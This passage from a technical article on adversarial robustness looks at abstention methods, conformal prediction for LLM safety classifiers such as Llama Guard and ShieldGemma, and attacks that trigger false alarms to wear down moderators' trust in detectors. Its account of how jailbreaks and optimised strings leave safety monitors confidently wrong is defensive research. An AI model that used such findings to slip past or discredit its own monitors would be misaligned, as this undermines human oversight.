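The null hypothesis here is that no category is closer than the others, so the method refuses by default. A small p-value is therefore a reason to answer, whereas a small conformal p-value is a reason to refuse. The table shows the share of each kind of image that the method refused.

| Dataset | Valid images | FGSM | PGD |
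|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.4% | 76.1% | 48.2% |
| Clothing | 9.2% | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| Street numbers | 10.0% | 49.8% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs | 11.2% | 62.1% | 17.4% |

On street numbers, the method refused a larger share of valid images than of PGD images, so applying it to a window flagged during such an attack would be worse than refusing inputs at random. A defender therefore has to measure the detector on the actual classifier and against several attacks. Dziedzic and colleagues also found that a stricter version could refuse 10% of valid handwritten digits, which they say might rule it out for some applications.

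### Refusing the least certain inputs

Selective prediction lets a classifier refuse inputs it is unsure about. The idea dates back at least to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the term selective classification. The defender ranks inputs by the classifier's confidence and refuses the lowest first. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong. If the 100 lowest-ranked inputs include 30 of the errors, refusing them lowers the error rate on the rest from 5% to 2.2%. If the next 100 include another ten errors, refusing those as well lowers the rate to 1.25%. The defender plots the error rate against the share of inputs refused and picks a point on the curve.

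Under attack, rejecting the least confident inputs can raise the error rate on the rest. Suppose a flagged window contains 70 valid inputs that the classifier gets right and 30 adversarial inputs on which it is confidently wrong. Rejecting the least confident 20 removes only valid inputs, so the error rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. In Leong's tests, DeBERTa was confidently wrong about most of the prompts that fooled it, scoring them as very safe.

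A better measure of confidence can't easily solve this. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a detector that reliably catches small worst-case alterations could be turned into a classifier that resists them, which researchers have been trying to build for years. The proof counts refusing an unaltered input as an error, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. Claims of near-perfect detection therefore deserve as much scrutiny as claims of a classifier that can't be fooled.

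### Limiting errors and refusals together

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a classifier can limit errors and unnecessary refusals at the same time, even if an attacker who knows everything about it chooses the inputs. Their result relies on several assumptions:

- There are two categories, and the correct label for any given input doesn't change after training.
- The correct rule belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d. This is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way.
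- The training examples are independent draws from valid traffic.
- Before it decides what to refuse, the method sees the whole batch of new inputs, without labels.

The method first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

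This limits errors because the correct rule is one of the candidates and agrees with the classifier on the training data. If the classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the answered inputs, the search would have continued. The method rarely refuses valid inputs because it never refuses a training example, and new valid inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

With n training examples and n new inputs, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

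ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Wrong answers make up at most a share ε of the batch, and so do refusals of inputs the attacker did not alter. Refusals of altered inputs have no such limit, because the right response may be to refuse all of them.

The guarantee is weak for a short window. With d = 10, roughly a flat boundary between categories described by nine features, and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2% for a million inputs and 17% for 10,000. For a window of 100, it exceeds 100%, so the bound is useless. More training data can't make up for a short window. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, errors and refusals together are at least proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples or new inputs, whichever is smaller. Real traffic also contains ambiguous inputs, and if even the best rule is wrong on 1% of traffic, the guarantee can't be much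 better than 10%.

The idea behind the method, using the whole batch to decide which inputs to refuse, is still useful. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues took handwritten letters their classifier got wrong and repeated them many times in the test batch, as a spammer might. A method that judges each letter by itself can't stop this, because the attacker only needs to find one error and repeat it. A version of their method that also compared the batch with the training examples kept accuracy high, and most of the letters it refused were adversarial. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which builds on this work, notes that seeing unlabelled new inputs is provably necessary for such a guarantee.

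Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method when the training data underrepresents some people, because the refusals would fall mostly on them. A monitor has the same problem if its reference set contains few inputs from a minority of its users.

### When abstention fails

Leong tested a practical version of the same idea. After an alarm, conformal prediction assigns each input a set of labels that the calibration data do not rule out. The system answers if the set contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise. The target for coverage, the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label, was 90%. Before the traffic changed, coverage was between 88% and 91.5%.

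To restore coverage, the system gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to distinguish the embeddings of old and new inputs. The table shows how many percentage points coverage fell with each change in traffic, and how many the weighting restored.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | Optimised strings |
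|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | lost 51.5, regained 39.0 | lost 8.5, regained 16.0 | lost 32.5, regained 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | lost 51.5, regained 0.5 | lost 9.0, regained 2.0 | gained 2.0, regained 0 |
| Llama Guard | lost 71.5, regained 1.5 | lost 35.0, regained 2.0 | lost 26.0, regained 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | lost 72.5, regained 0.5 | lost 22.5, regained 7.5 | lost 44.5, regained 6.0 |

The weighting mostly failed because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the simple classifier can separate old and new inputs perfectly. Every calibration example then looks completely unlike the new traffic and gets the minimum weight. Equal weights change nothing, so the method stops adapting without any visible error. Some of the small gains in the table come from a detail of the formula that slightly widens the sets.

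Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weighting failed again for both. Leong did not repeat this test on the other kinds of traffic.

A system can reach 100% coverage by putting both labels in every set and abstaining on everything, so high coverage alone doesn't show that the method works. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so the effect on valid users is unknown. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the losses in the table partly reflect the change in labels.

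### Alarms that the attacker wants

An attacker may trigger alarms on purpose so that the service refuses valid users, and *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies such attacks on language model safeguards. An automatic response can let the attacker block many valid inputs by sending only a few. If about 28 strange inputs trigger an alarm and the service rejects that window, it also refuses 72 valid inputs, fewer than three for each one the attacker sent. If the service instead refuses all traffic for the next hour, the same 28 inputs block about 42,000 valid ones. Tightening a per-input detector for an hour, so that it refuses 5% of valid inputs, would block about 2,100.

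Attackers can also cause false alarms to waste moderators' time and make them stop trusting the detector, so that the company may eventually switch it off. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes such an attack on text classifiers. It makes the attack detector raise an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer, so moderators who check the alarm find nothing wrong.

The defender should limit how many valid inputs an automatic response can refuse per alarm and per day. Once the service reaches the daily limit, a person should decide whether to keep rejecting inputs. Limiting the accounts that sent the strangest inputs is the hardest response for an attacker to abuse, because it mostly hurts the attacker.
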